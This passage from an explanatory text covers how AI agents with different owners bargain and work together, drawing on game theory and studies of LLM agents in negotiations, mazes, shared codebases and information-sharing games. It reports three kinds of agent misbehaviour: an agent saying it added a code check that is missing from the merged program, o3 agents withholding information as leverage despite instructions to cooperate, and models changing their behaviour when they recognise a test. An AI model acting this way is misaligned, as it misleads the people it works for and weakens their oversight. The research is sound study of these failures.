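They did much worse in a game where two agents collect coins on a grid. The agents must reach one kind of coin together to take it, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Each agent can take the other kind alone if it has the right colour. Some agents learned to maximise the total gain, which means always taking the shared coins. Others learned to value equality as well, which means letting the agent that gains less take some coins alone. A pair scores 1 if it does as well as possible under either goal and 0 if cooperation fails completely.

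| First agent's rule | Second agent: total | Second agent: equality | Second agent: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two agents with different rules scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other. The likely reason is the same as for the airlines, whose demands add up to 11 if each insists on the rule that favours it and to 9 if they swap. Punishment probably made the failures worse, because the agents sometimes mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating and retaliated.

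The agents that accept either rule first check whether the other agent is following a rule on their own list. If it is, they choose again from the list. They punish only behaviour that fits none of the rules. Making one agent flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was made flexible.

However, flexibility makes an agent easier to exploit. A flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up following the stubborn agent's rule, so each owner is tempted to build a stubborn agent and let the others adapt. Stastny and colleagues prove that an agent cannot fully escape this trade-off by being cleverer. The more kinds of partner it can reach a good deal with, the more they can exploit it. A platform could reduce the problem by publishing one division rule that applies unless both agents choose another.

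### Private information and bluffing

So far, each airline has known the other's fallback. In practice, agents often don't know this, and the Nash solution then gives both sides a reason to exaggerate their own fallbacks. If GB Airlines claims that it could earn 6 alone, and Air International believes it, GB Airlines' share rises from 6 to 7 and Air International's falls from 4 to 3. Air International therefore has reason to doubt such a claim even when it is true.

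Uncertainty about the other side's alternatives can prevent a deal even when neither agent makes a mistake. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that GB Airlines has another offer worth 7, and only GB Airlines knows whether it does. Air International can make one final offer. If it offers 7, GB Airlines accepts and Air International keeps 3. If it offers 4, it keeps 6 when there is no other offer and falls back to 2 when there is, for an average of 5. It therefore offers 4, and the deal fails a quarter of the time, even though in those cases both would have done better with 2.5 for Air International and 7.5 for GB Airlines.

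A buyer and a seller may each know only what an item is worth to themselves, so that neither can be sure a trade is worthwhile. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rules can then secure every worthwhile trade if both sides are free to refuse and nobody subsidises them.

Agents also hide information that could increase their joint gain. A buyer who needs a web address before a product launch will conceal the deadline, because the seller could use it to raise the price. But the seller may also want a quick sale, and if both keep quiet, neither learns that they share this goal. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a remedy with 344 people who negotiated the sale of a web address in pairs. Half of the pairs kept their original deal. For the other half, a language model (GPT-4.1) interviewed each side in confidence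 after the deal and proposed a revised version, which replaced the original only if both accepted.

Both sides accepted the revised deal 87 percent of the time. People in these pairs rated satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale. The revised deals rarely changed the price but added other terms that the pairs had almost never thought of. Yang and Nyarko argue that people can safely be open at this stage because the seller can no longer use the buyer's deadline to push up the price.

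The bargainers were people, so LLM agents may respond differently. The method also suits a single sale better than a long relationship. If the airlines expect to negotiate again next year, either may worry that the revised terms will reveal information the other can use then.

### Threats

A threat can increase an agent's share by lowering the other agent's fallback. Suppose GB Airlines threatens to start a price war if the talks fail, which would reduce Air International's fallback from 2 to 0 and its own from 4 to 3. If Air International believes the threat, the two can still agree and avoid the price war, but the Nash solution now gives Air International 3.5 and GB Airlines 6.5, instead of 4 and 6.

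Air International might not believe the threat, because once the talks had failed, GB Airlines would lose 1 by carrying it out. To make the threat credible, GB Airlines could build an agent that always carries out its threats. But Air International could build an agent that never gives in to them. If both airlines build these agents before learning about the other's, they end up with 3 and 0, which is worse for both than if they had never negotiated. A platform could make threats less useful by fixing in advance what happens if talks fail, for example by requiring both airlines to keep their current fares for several months.

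### How LLM agents bargain

In recent experiments, LLM agents rarely fail to agree, but the terms they agree on vary widely. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller and a buyer had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the goods was high or low. The agents took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both earned nothing if they failed to agree. The prompts explained how to calculate profits but gave no advice about strategy.

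When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, 98.9 percent of the negotiations ended in a deal, and the deals captured 95.4 percent of the possible profit. The agents took about three rounds on average, while perfectly rational agents would have needed 1.25. If delay reduces a deal's value, as the prompts told the agents it did, they lost about a third of the possible value.

Some of these deals lost money for one side, even though the agents had instructions to reject any offer that would lose them money. The weakest model from each company was involved in loss-making deals 19.2 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle models and zero for the strongest. GPT-4o-mini did worst, with a loss for one side in 36.2 percent of its negotiations. An owner that uses a cheap model should have ordinary software check the profit on every deal before it becomes binding.

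Liang and Xu also paired a stronger OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, with a weaker one, GPT-5-mini. The table shows the percentage of the profit that went to the buyer.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 37.9 | 35.2 |
| **GPT-5-mini sells** | 52.3 | 41.9 |

The stronger model got a larger share of the gain as both seller and buyer. As a seller, it kept 64.8 percent against the weaker buyer, partly by holding out for longer. The advantage was less consistent between models from different companies. Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27.3 percent when it sold to the strongest models from OpenAI and Google, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 47.9 percent as a seller and took 66.7 percent as a buyer. An owner should therefore test a model in the role it will play and against the models it is likely to meet.

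All 1,440 negotiations between models from different companies ended in a deal, so the clash of fairness rules that Stastny and colleagues found did not occur. One reason may be that the models tended towards an even split. When the seller could wait and the buyer could not, the buyer should in theory have got about 13 percent of the profit, but buyers got 40.2 percent when models negotiated with copies of themselves. Agreement was also easy because nobody had told the agents to insist on a fairness rule and even a poor deal was better than none. Agents with good alternatives to a deal would probably walk away more often.

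Agents that almost always reach a deal can still bargain poorly. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 LLM agents and measured how much of the available gain each one secured. Among agents that reached a deal at least 97 percent of the time, scores ranged from 0.522 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which had the highest agreement rate of any agent tested (99.9 percent), to 0.694 for Claude Opus 4.6. Every model secured less when the conversation contained useful clues about the other side. Smaller models had trouble using the other side's private information even when the researchers gave it to them.

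Anthropic found a similar gap between stronger and weaker models when agents traded real belongings for its employees. The company ran four versions of the market at the same time, and in two of them each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 or the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

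Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale, after adjusting for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. Prompts may matter more when the people writing them are trying to win. Liang and Xu describe a competition run by Vaccaro and others in which 286 people wrote prompts for agents, which then held 182,812 negotiations with each other. The strategy in the prompt was a central influence on the results.

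The employees did not seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. On a fairness scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. Satisfied users may still be getting poor deals, so an owner who wants to know whether an agent bargains well should give the same task to a different agent and compare the prices.

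## Producing one result together

To sell a guaranteed connection from Paris to Edinburgh, the airlines have to plan it, keep to the plan when a flight runs late, and put in enough effort for it to work, besides agreeing on how to split the fare. Unlike with the spare seats, one airline's failure can make the other's work worthless, and it may be hard to tell afterwards which airline was at fault. Conflicting goals make this harder, because each agent bears the full burden of its own effort but gets only part of the benefit.

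### What a shared plan requires

*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) defines what the members of a group must believe and intend for the group to have a plan, which it calls a SharedPlan. Grosz and Kraus meant the definition as a specification for agent designers. In their main example, Kate and Dan cook dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make the dessert together.

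The theory distinguishes two kinds of intention. Dan intends *to* make the lasagna, so he must believe that he can, work out how, and eventually do it. He also intends *that* Kate be able to make the appetizer. This second intention stops him from adopting plans that would get in her way, such as using the only pan when she needs it, and may lead him to help her, but it doesn't commit him to any particular action.

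The members also need mutual belief, which means that each believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on. Finally, they need a recipe, a set of smaller actions that add up to the whole, with constraints such as their timing. A SharedPlan that is still incomplete has these parts:

1. The members mutually believe that all of them are committed to the group's success.
2. They mutually believe that a recipe exists. If they know only part of it, they have a complete plan for finding the rest.
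3. When one member is to do an action, that member intends to do it, and the group mutually believes that it intends to and can. The other members intend that it succeed.
4. When several members are to do an action, they have a SharedPlan of their own for it, and the rest of the group intends that they succeed.
5. The group may contract an action out to someone else, in which case it needs a plan for getting the contractor to do it.
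6. For an action that nobody has taken on yet, the members mutually believe that someone could do it, and each is considering a commitment to getting it done.

When Kate and Dan cook dinner together, they don't need to know the details of each other's dishes, but they both need to know how they will make the dessert. Kate may have decided to make mushroom puffs before finding a recipe. If Dan pays Tony to make the noodles, Tony is a contractor and doesn't need to care how the dinner turns out.

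Agents therefore don't have to finish planning before they start. But an action stays unresolved until they agree which agent will do it, that agent intends to do it, and it has told the others enough for them to rely on that agent. If the agent later finds that it can't do the action, the plan becomes incomplete again.

For the ticket from Paris to Edinburgh, Air International plans the flight to London, GB Airlines plans the flight to Edinburgh, and a subgroup of staff from both plans the transfer. They might contract a hotel for stranded passengers. They could put off deciding who pays for it, but they should decide before the first missed connection.

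SharedPlans also include a rule about when to help. Suppose Dan is chopping onions for his sauce and Kate needs one too. Dan considers chopping it for her if he expects that doing so will save him time or effort on the whole dinner, perhaps because he would otherwise have to wait for her. Grosz and Kraus let the designer set how large the saving must be. The rule only requires Dan to consider helping, since he may have more urgent things to do. It counts only the agent's own time and effort, so even an agent with no concern for its partner can follow it. Grosz and Kraus note that a more charitable agent would also count the time and effort of others.

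### Telling partners that the goal is gone

A joint plan can fail because one agent stops without telling the other. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, illustrate this with two drivers. B doesn't know the way home, so A leads and B follows until B recognises the road. Suppose each driver intends only to do their own part for as long as the other does. If A forgets where B lives and realises this, A's goal has become impossible, and A can speed off without breaking the agreement. If B recognises the road, B can pull over to enjoy the scenery. Even if both drivers are considerate, B might interpret an unexpected turn by A as a sign that A has given up.

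Levesque and colleagues therefore define a joint commitment to a goal p, made for some reason q. It begins with a mutual belief that p is not yet true and that both agents want it to be. Then, until they mutually believe that p is true, that p is impossible or that q no longer holds, each agent must be in one of three states:

- It is still pursuing p.
- It believes that they have achieved p and is trying to make this mutually known.
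- It believes that p is impossible and is trying to make this mutually known.

An agent that privately discovers that the goal is impossible may stop pursuing it, but must then tell its partner. The partner keeps working until it hears. This can waste some effort, but the partner does not have to quit at the first doubt because it knows it will eventually be told. In the convoy, B signals before turning off, and A assumes that B is still following until B signals.

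Agents producing one result together are each committed to the whole result. If an agent learns that its partner can't lift one end of a piano, it may refuse to lift the other, because lifting one end alone achieves nothing. If the partner fumbles, the agent will want to repeat its own part so that the joint task succeeds.

This bookkeeping takes effort, but Cohen and Levesque argue in *Teamwork* (1991) that it lets agents share the load in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings. MIT OpenCourseWare reading notes on the paper list three occasions for telling the team that an activity is over: when the goal has been achieved, is impossible or is no longer relevant.

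The convoy example was partly a criticism of an early version of SharedPlans by Grosz and Candace Sidner, which relied on each agent's intention to do its own part. The 1996 version adds commitments to the partner's success, which Grosz and Kraus expect will lead agents to share status updates as well as help each other. SharedPlans still describes in more detail how a group divides a task and fills gaps in its plan, while the theory of joint commitment is more exact about when an agent may stop. A designer can take the structure of the plan from SharedPlans and the rules for leaving it from Levesque and colleagues.

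### Can agents with their own goals share a plan?

Agents with different owners can meet most of these conditions for selfish reasons. Air International wants GB Airlines' flight to succeed because its own share of the fare depends on it. It therefore intends its partner to succeed on that flight, even though it would be happy to see GB Airlines lose passengers on every other route. Bratman's account of shared activity also doesn't require unselfish motives.

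Mutual belief is harder to form because each airline has to reveal when its aircraft are free and how often they run late, and a competitor could use this information. An airline may also overstate what it can do to win the contract. The partners can reveal only the shared parts of the plan, as Kate and Dan do.

Trust is even harder to establish. Levesque and colleagues' definition rules out a joint commitment if either side suspects the other's goals, or even believes that the other suspects it. They compare this to international treaties, which usually depend on ways to verify compliance, and say their theory describes commitment but doesn't explain how to create it between potential adversaries. Agents from rival companies have good reason to suspect each other, so they probably need payments, repeated dealings or another mechanism before they can commit to a joint result.

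An agent's private commitments may also compete with the joint one. Suppose the connection earns GB Airlines 3 one day and a charter company offers 5 for the same aircraft. If GB Airlines accepts, it gains 2, and Air International loses 4 on stranded passengers (the airline figures in this section are illustrative). The joint goal is still possible and GB Airlines knows it, so a better offer is not by itself a reason to leave. But an agent that maximises its owner's profit will leave anyway unless leaving costs it something.

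The airlines could agree that whoever withdraws pays the other's loss. GB Airlines would then get 5 − 4 = 1 from the charter, so it would keep flying the connection for 3. If the charter company offered 8, GB Airlines would get 4 after paying, so it would leave, and Air International would be no worse off. The airlines could put such terms in the reason q, which can also include an expiry date or a list of acceptable grounds for withdrawal, so that an agent with a better use for its aircraft can withdraw honestly. An airline that pays for withdrawing would still have a duty to tell its partner, since a day's notice might let Air International rebook its passengers.

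### Why each agent does too little

Even agents that keep to the plan may not work hard enough. Suppose two agents produce one result whose value is the sum of their efforts, e₁ + e₂. An effort of e costs the agent that makes it e²/2, so each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. They split the output equally, and agent 1 gets

(e₁ + e₂)/2 − e₁²/2.

One more unit of effort adds 1 to the output but only one half to agent 1's share. The cost of effort rises at the rate e₁, so agent 1 stops at e₁ = 0.5, whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 does the same, so together they produce 1 at a total cost of 0.25, which leaves a surplus of 0.75. If both chose an effort of 1, they would produce 2 at a total cost of 1, leaving the highest possible surplus, 1.

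The table gives the payoff of the agent in the row.

| | Partner's effort is 1 | Partner's effort is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Own effort is 1** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Own effort is 0.5** | 0.625 | 0.375 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one over spare seats, except that agents hold back effort instead of refusing. The free-riding gets worse as the group grows. With ten agents and an equal split, each gets a tenth of what its effort adds, so it chooses an effort of 0.1. The surplus is then 0.95 out of a possible 5.

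Changing the shares doesn't help. If agent 1 takes 70 percent of the output and agent 2 takes 30 percent, they choose efforts of 0.7 and 0.3, and the surplus falls from 0.75 to 0.71. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) identified this as a general problem for teams that divide everything they produce. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes that fills in the proof, states the result for two or more agents who produce something together. Nobody can observe another agent's effort, so the sharing rule can depend only on the total. Output rises with each agent's effort but never at an increasing rate, and the cost of effort rises but never at a decreasing rate. If the best efforts are all above zero, no rule that always shares out exactly the whole output makes those efforts a Nash equilibrium. This includes rules that fine some agents and rules under which the shares jump.

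In the numerical example, suppose both agents work at the best level of 1, and one secretly cuts its effort by 0.01. Output falls from 2 to 1.99, and that agent saves almost 0.01 in effort. To deter this, the rule must cut the agent's share by at least as much as the agent saves. But the drop in output doesn't show which agent was responsible, so the rule must cut both shares by that amount, almost 0.02 altogether. It can't, because output has fallen by only 0.01 and the rule has to hand out everything that is left.

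### Throwing output away

The agents can avoid the problem in the theorem by not always sharing out the whole output. Suppose each agent gets 1 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. If agent 2 chooses an effort of 1, agent 1 ends up with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 by doing the same. It would get no share of the output if it did less, and its share wouldn't grow if it did more. It is therefore an equilibrium for both agents to choose the best effort level, 1, and when they do, they keep everything they produce.

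Under this rule, the agents must give up all the output if it reaches only 1.9, although both would rather split it. If they expect to split it anyway, the threat won't deter either of them, so they need a third party to enforce the rule. Holmstrom suggested that this gives firms with a separate owner an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among the people doing the work.

But if a third party keeps the forfeited output, it profits when the team fails. It could pay one agent slightly more than 1 to fall just short, enough to cover that agent's lost pay, and keep output worth almost 2. A safer rule would destroy the output or give it to someone with no influence over the work.

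There are also bad equilibria. If agent 2 does nothing, agent 1 would have to spend 2 on effort to earn 1, so it does nothing too. Efforts of 0.6 and 1.4 are also an equilibrium, in which one agent gets 0.82 and the other 0.02. The agents must therefore agree on who does how much, which is one thing a shared plan provides.

Bad luck can also undo the benefit. Suppose that something outside the agents' control halves the output one time in five. Agents that work at the best level then average 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 each, about what they would get from an equal split without the threat. An all-or-nothing rule is therefore a poor choice for a team that often has bad luck.

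In *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, Rasmusen (1987) found that Holmstrom's repair does not generally work for agents that dislike risk. But their dislike of risk allows a different rule that shares out the whole output, which Rasmusen called a "massacre" contract. It punishes all but one of the agents when output is too low. With two agents, this could mean fining one at random and giving the money to the other. A cautious agent would work harder to avoid this gamble, but an agent that cares only about its average payoff, such as a booking agent built to maximise average profit, would not mind it, because it is as likely to receive the fine as to pay it.

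### Making the parts visible

The theorem depends on nobody being able to see who did what, so the most direct remedy is to measure each agent's effort, where possible, and share the output in proportion to it. Each agent then gets 1 for every unit of its own effort and chooses an effort of 1. For coding agents, the measurable parts of the work might be separate functions, each with its own tests.

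*How to share it out* (2017) shows that a noisy ranking of the members' efforts can solve the free-riding problem, and points out that a ranking requires less information than paying for each unit of work. Suppose that an agent's chance of ranking first rises by 5 percentage points for every 0.1 by which its effort exceeds its partner's. The agents split the output equally, and the one that ranks second pays 0.5 to the other. An extra 0.1 of effort brings an agent 0.05 through its share of the output and 0.05 on average through the ranking. Together these equal the extra output, so both agents choose an effort of 1, and no output is thrown away. The weakness is that each agent gains when the other ranks lower, which gives it a reason to spoil the other's contribution. This is easy to do in joint work, and could do more harm than the free-riding.

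Two agents may not need a monitor, because each can work out the other's effort from the total and its own, even if it couldn't prove it to a court. If they work together repeatedly, each can threaten to go back to an effort of 0.5 for good if the other holds back. An agent that cuts its effort from 1 to 0.5 gains 0.125 now but loses 0.125 in every later round, so the threat works if the chance of another round is at least one half. In a larger group, an agent can tell that somebody held back but not who. Giving each agent a weight λ on its partner's payoff also helps, because each then chooses an effort of (1 + λ)/2. A weight of 0.5 raises effort from 0.5 to 0.75.

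The airlines could also break the work into contracts. Air International could buy a block of seats from London to Edinburgh, sell the whole ticket itself and compensate passengers who miss the connection. GB Airlines would get a fixed price for each seat on a flight that departs as promised. Air International would bear the full cost of its delays, so it would have a strong reason to avoid them.

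This turns the collaboration back into exchange. GB Airlines is now a supplier, like Tony with his noodles, so its agent has no reason to hold the flight for a late plane from Paris unless the contract provides for that. Exchange is better when the parties can foresee and check most of what each part needs.

Measuring or paying for some of the parts does not have this effect on its own. The work is still a collaboration as long as each agent depends on the whole result and has a reason to care about it. The airlines might pay each other for punctual flights, which they can check, and also split a bonus for every passenger who makes the connection. They would free-ride a little on the bonus, but it would still give GB Airlines' agent a reason to wait for the late plane.

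### Models that succeed alone and fail in pairs

Recent experiments with LLM agents have found serious problems in joint work even when no agent gains by holding back. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Two agents worked on each maze with a shared goal and no individual goals. Each received a copy of the map with about half the squares hidden, and together the copies showed the whole maze. The agents could talk freely for up to 50 turns, but both had to agree on each move.

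The researchers first gave each model the complete map, and then both half-maps, to check that it could solve the maze alone. They scored each attempt by the fraction of the distance to the exit that the agents covered, so reaching the exit scored 1. About half the models were nearly perfect with the complete map, and around a third did significantly worse with two half-maps. When the researchers paired each model with a copy of itself, almost all did worse than they had alone. Scores dropped most for small models trained to imitate larger ones.

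Many failures began with a misunderstanding about words. In one conversation, a Grok 3 agent gave positions as (row, column), and another copy of Grok 3 read them as (column, row). Neither noticed, because the start and the exit had the same coordinates in both systems. In the theory's terms, the agents lacked a mutual belief about the map, so they had no common recipe.

The opening message made a large difference. OpenAI's o3 began by defining a coordinate system, stating where it was and asking for the missing squares. Paired with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, it scored 0.77 when it started the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, partly because o3 copied its partner's vaguer style. Two weak agents also did substantially better when o3 wrote the first message and they continued alone, but bringing o3 in later helped less. An owner who can afford only limited use of a stronger model would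 therefore do better to use it at the start of the conversation.

### Separate tasks in one program

Agents in programming tasks have something closer to goals of their own. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents each add a different feature to the same program. Each agent sees only its own feature and works on a separate copy of the program, but they can message each other at any time. A task counts as a success only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. The features are always compatible, but in 77.3 percent of the tasks the reference solutions clash, so the agents have to fit their changes together.

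Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25 percent of the time, about half as often as one agent that built both features. On 46 of the tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30 percent with four.

Messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps without significantly raising their success rate. They did reduce clashing edits, especially when an agent sent a plan in its first turn, which was associated with a conflict rate of 29.4 percent instead of 51.5 percent. But agents that agreed on who would edit which lines often failed to agree on what the code should do. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) also tests for this kind of failure, in which separate agents' changes merge cleanly but the resulting program doesn't work.

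Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failures to find their causes. In 42 percent, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner would not carry it out. In 32 percent, an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged program. The remaining 26 percent were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered. A duty to report is meant to prevent broken promises like these, but a report helps only if it is true. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents send evidence that a partner can check without seeing the rest of the work, such as the exact definition of a function.

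The agents in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) come closest to having different owners. Each works for a separate developer and at first may not know the other exists. The researchers built 155 pairs of requests. In the 70 complementary pairs, the agents have to agree on how two pieces of code will connect. In the 85 contradictory pairs, both requests change the same code in incompatible ways, although there is one solution that satisfies both.

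The table shows how often, in percent, Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests on the 85 pairs (of both kinds).

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent has both requests** | 62 | 86 |
| **Two agents work one after the other** | 54 | 77 |
| **Two agents work at once, unaware of each other** | 16 | 57 |
| **Each knows that another agent exists** | 26 | 60 |
| **They can also send messages** | 20 | 63 |
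| **They can also see each other's requests** | 56 | 83 |

Three open-weight models, each tested in two coding tools, showed the same large drop when the agents worked at the same time. The agents were mostly competent at their own jobs. In 58 percent of the contradictory failures, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no combination of the two agents' code passed both sets of tests.

Letting the agents see each other's requests recovered most of the loss, which suggests that they needed to know what the other developer wanted. But the researchers also told these agents to solve both problems together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the information and how much from the common goal. Rival companies may be unwilling to share their requests or give their agents a common goal.

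Agents working in turn did nearly as well as a single agent, and cost about the same as agents working at once. But taking turns would be slow with a hundred agents, and it gives the last one an advantage. On contradictory tasks, the second agent overwrote the first one's work in 23 percent of handovers. When agents working in turn overwrote work, the first developer's request succeeded 37 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent otherwise. The second developer's request succeeded about equally often either way, so the second agent has little reason to avoid overwriting. Showing agents the history of edits raised the rate of overwriting from 15 to 30 percent, apparently because they mistook their partner's work for failed attempts at their own task.

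Some pairs agreed on a correct design and still failed, for example because their plan didn't assign the merging to either agent and each left it to the other. A designer can prevent this failure with little effort by having the agents assign every remaining task, including merging, before they start work.

Mediratta and colleagues contrast their agents with large teams of agents that know about each other and share a goal. Such teams have succeeded at work such as searching for mathematical proofs. In Mediratta and colleagues' tasks, as in *CooperBench*, the agents had separate assignments, but both could fully complete theirs and neither was penalized for effort. The results therefore probably understate the difficulty for agents that also have a reason to free-ride. The reasoning models that held back in Li and Shirado's shared-fund game had such a reason, but they only had to choose how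 much to contribute, not build anything together.

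## Testing whether agents cooperate and who pays for it

To judge a finished system, an evaluator needs to know what each owner earns when the agents ignore each other and what each would earn if all the agents helped. For the airlines, these amounts are 1 and 2 (all the airline figures in this section are illustrative), so an airline that earns 1.7 has captured 70 percent of the possible gain. Measuring the lower amount usually requires a separate run with the exchange between the agents switched off.

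The evaluator should do this calculation for each owner. If Air International's agent always helps and GB Airlines' agent never does, Air International earns 0 and GB Airlines earns 3, an average of 1.5. The airlines would also average 1.5 if both agents chose at random whether to help, but in the first case Air International would do better to leave.

A low score also doesn't show whether the agents were unwilling to help, or were willing but bad at asking for help or using it.

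### Telling unwillingness from inability

Yadav and colleagues designed their experiment on free help to separate these two causes. Ten agents, all running the same model, work for 20 rounds. Each starts with a different part of a set of 100 pieces of information. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four specific pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as many times as it wants.

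Sending a piece costs nothing, and the sender keeps a copy. A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, so answering a request doesn't change an agent's own revenue. Every agent's prompt includes instructions to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate with the others.

The best strategy is to ask every agent that holds a missing piece for it, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. An agent that makes its requests in one round can submit the tasks in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in total. A simple program that followed this strategy finished 204, and the researchers used that number as the maximum.

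They then automated one side of the exchange at a time:

- With automated requests, the system asks every holder for every piece that an agent needs. The agents decide whether to send the pieces and when to submit tasks.
- With automated replies, the system truthfully grants every request. The agents decide what to ask for and when to submit tasks.

The table shows how many tasks the agents finished, as a percentage of the ceiling.

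| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| **o3-mini** | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| **o3** | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 finished 17 percent of the possible tasks, while the less capable o3-mini finished 50 percent. When the system sent the replies, o3 reached 95 percent, so it could ask for information and use it. Automating the requests did not help, which suggests that the agents were withholding information. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, by contrast, answered requests well but were poor at making them.

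The agents' private notes support this diagnosis of o3. About 39 percent of its notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none of the notes from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent planned to bargain with a piece of information, although the game had no market.

The case of o3-mini is less clear. Yadav and colleagues count it among the unwilling models because its score fell to 17 percent when the system made the requests. But only 0.1 percent of its notes contained such language, and it still answered 77 percent of requests. It also submitted only 61 percent of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, down from 95 percent. The number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it. An evaluator using this method should keep the number of requests realistic and check that the agent is still doing its other work.

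Companies have since released much stronger models, so the method is now more useful than the ranking. Evaluators should also test groups of the size the owner plans to use. When the researchers doubled the number of agents to 20, the ceiling almost doubled, but DeepSeek-R1's agents finished no more tasks than before.

If GB Airlines' agent never releases seats, the evaluator can use a script to send it clear, correctly formatted requests, which rules out a fault in Air International's agent. A second script can grant every request GB Airlines' agent makes, to test whether it can sell the seats it receives. If it sells them well but still releases none, the evaluator can repeat the test with seats that would otherwise fly empty. If the agent releases those seats, it is holding back the others because giving them up would lose money, so the rules need to change.

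### Matching the remedy to the cause

Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. The first spelled out the best strategy in the prompt. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task. The third hid the other agents' revenues, the public messages and the agent's own earlier notes, in case comparisons were making the agents competitive. The table shows the percentage change in finished tasks for five of the models.

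| Model | Explicit instructions | Bonus for sharing | Less information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | +83 | +191 | +22 |
| **GPT-5 mini** | +99 | +75 | +49 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | +78 | +47 | +26 |
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | +64 | +20 | +114 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | +6 | −5 | −15 |

The researchers conclude that instructions help models that lack ability, while bonuses help models that are unwilling. This fits o3, whose output rose from 34 tasks to 100 with the bonus. GPT-5 mini fits less well, because it had the same pattern of scores as an unwilling model but gained more from instructions than from the bonus. It may have failed to infer that maximising the group's revenue meant answering every request. Evaluators can therefore use the diagnosis to choose which remedy to try first, but they still have to test whether it works.

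Results can also remain poor after large percentage gains. GPT-4.1 mini more than doubled its output when it had less information, but only from 12 tasks to 25. Even with the bonus, o3 finished less than half of what was possible. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with less information, perhaps because its agents had been using the public messages to follow the group's progress.

### Why simple games may be poor predictors

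Much of the evidence about how agents cooperate comes from games like the prisoner's dilemma. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that experiments with these games cannot provide strong evidence of how advanced agents will behave in real deployments. She gives four reasons.

Simple games leave out too much for their results to apply to complicated settings. In more realistic simulations, a bad outcome may come from weak reasoning rather than unwillingness to cooperate. One way to tell these two causes apart is to automate one side of an exchange, as Yadav and colleagues did.

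Language models are also sensitive to wording, which may partly explain why GPT-4o cooperated much more often in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma than in *CoopEval*. Their training data probably also covers the famous games, and what they learned from it may not apply elsewhere.

Tilli's third reason is that current agents are not very good at pursuing goals. If an agent helps only because it has failed to notice that refusing has a higher payoff, it may stop helping once it becomes more capable. This objection is now somewhat weaker, because recent models in *CoopEval* nearly always found the choice with the highest payoff in a single meeting. It still applies to results from older models, such as Llama 2.

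Models sometimes recognise that they are in a test and change their behaviour. A game with two neutrally labelled options and a table of points is easy to recognise as a test, because it looks nothing like the work that companies give to agents.

### Measuring an agent's properties instead

Tilli proposes that researchers study the properties that make agents cooperate or fail to cooperate. They would need to find out how each property affects what happens when agents interact, and how strongly a given agent has it. Piatti and colleagues' shared-lake experiment is an example of the first.

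Tilli lists 27 properties in five groups, based on a 2025 workshop. The last column of the table applies each group to a booking agent.

| Group | Some of the properties | Possible test for a booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic motives** | Altruism, spite, impartiality, patience | Does it give up profit just to make the other airline earn less? |
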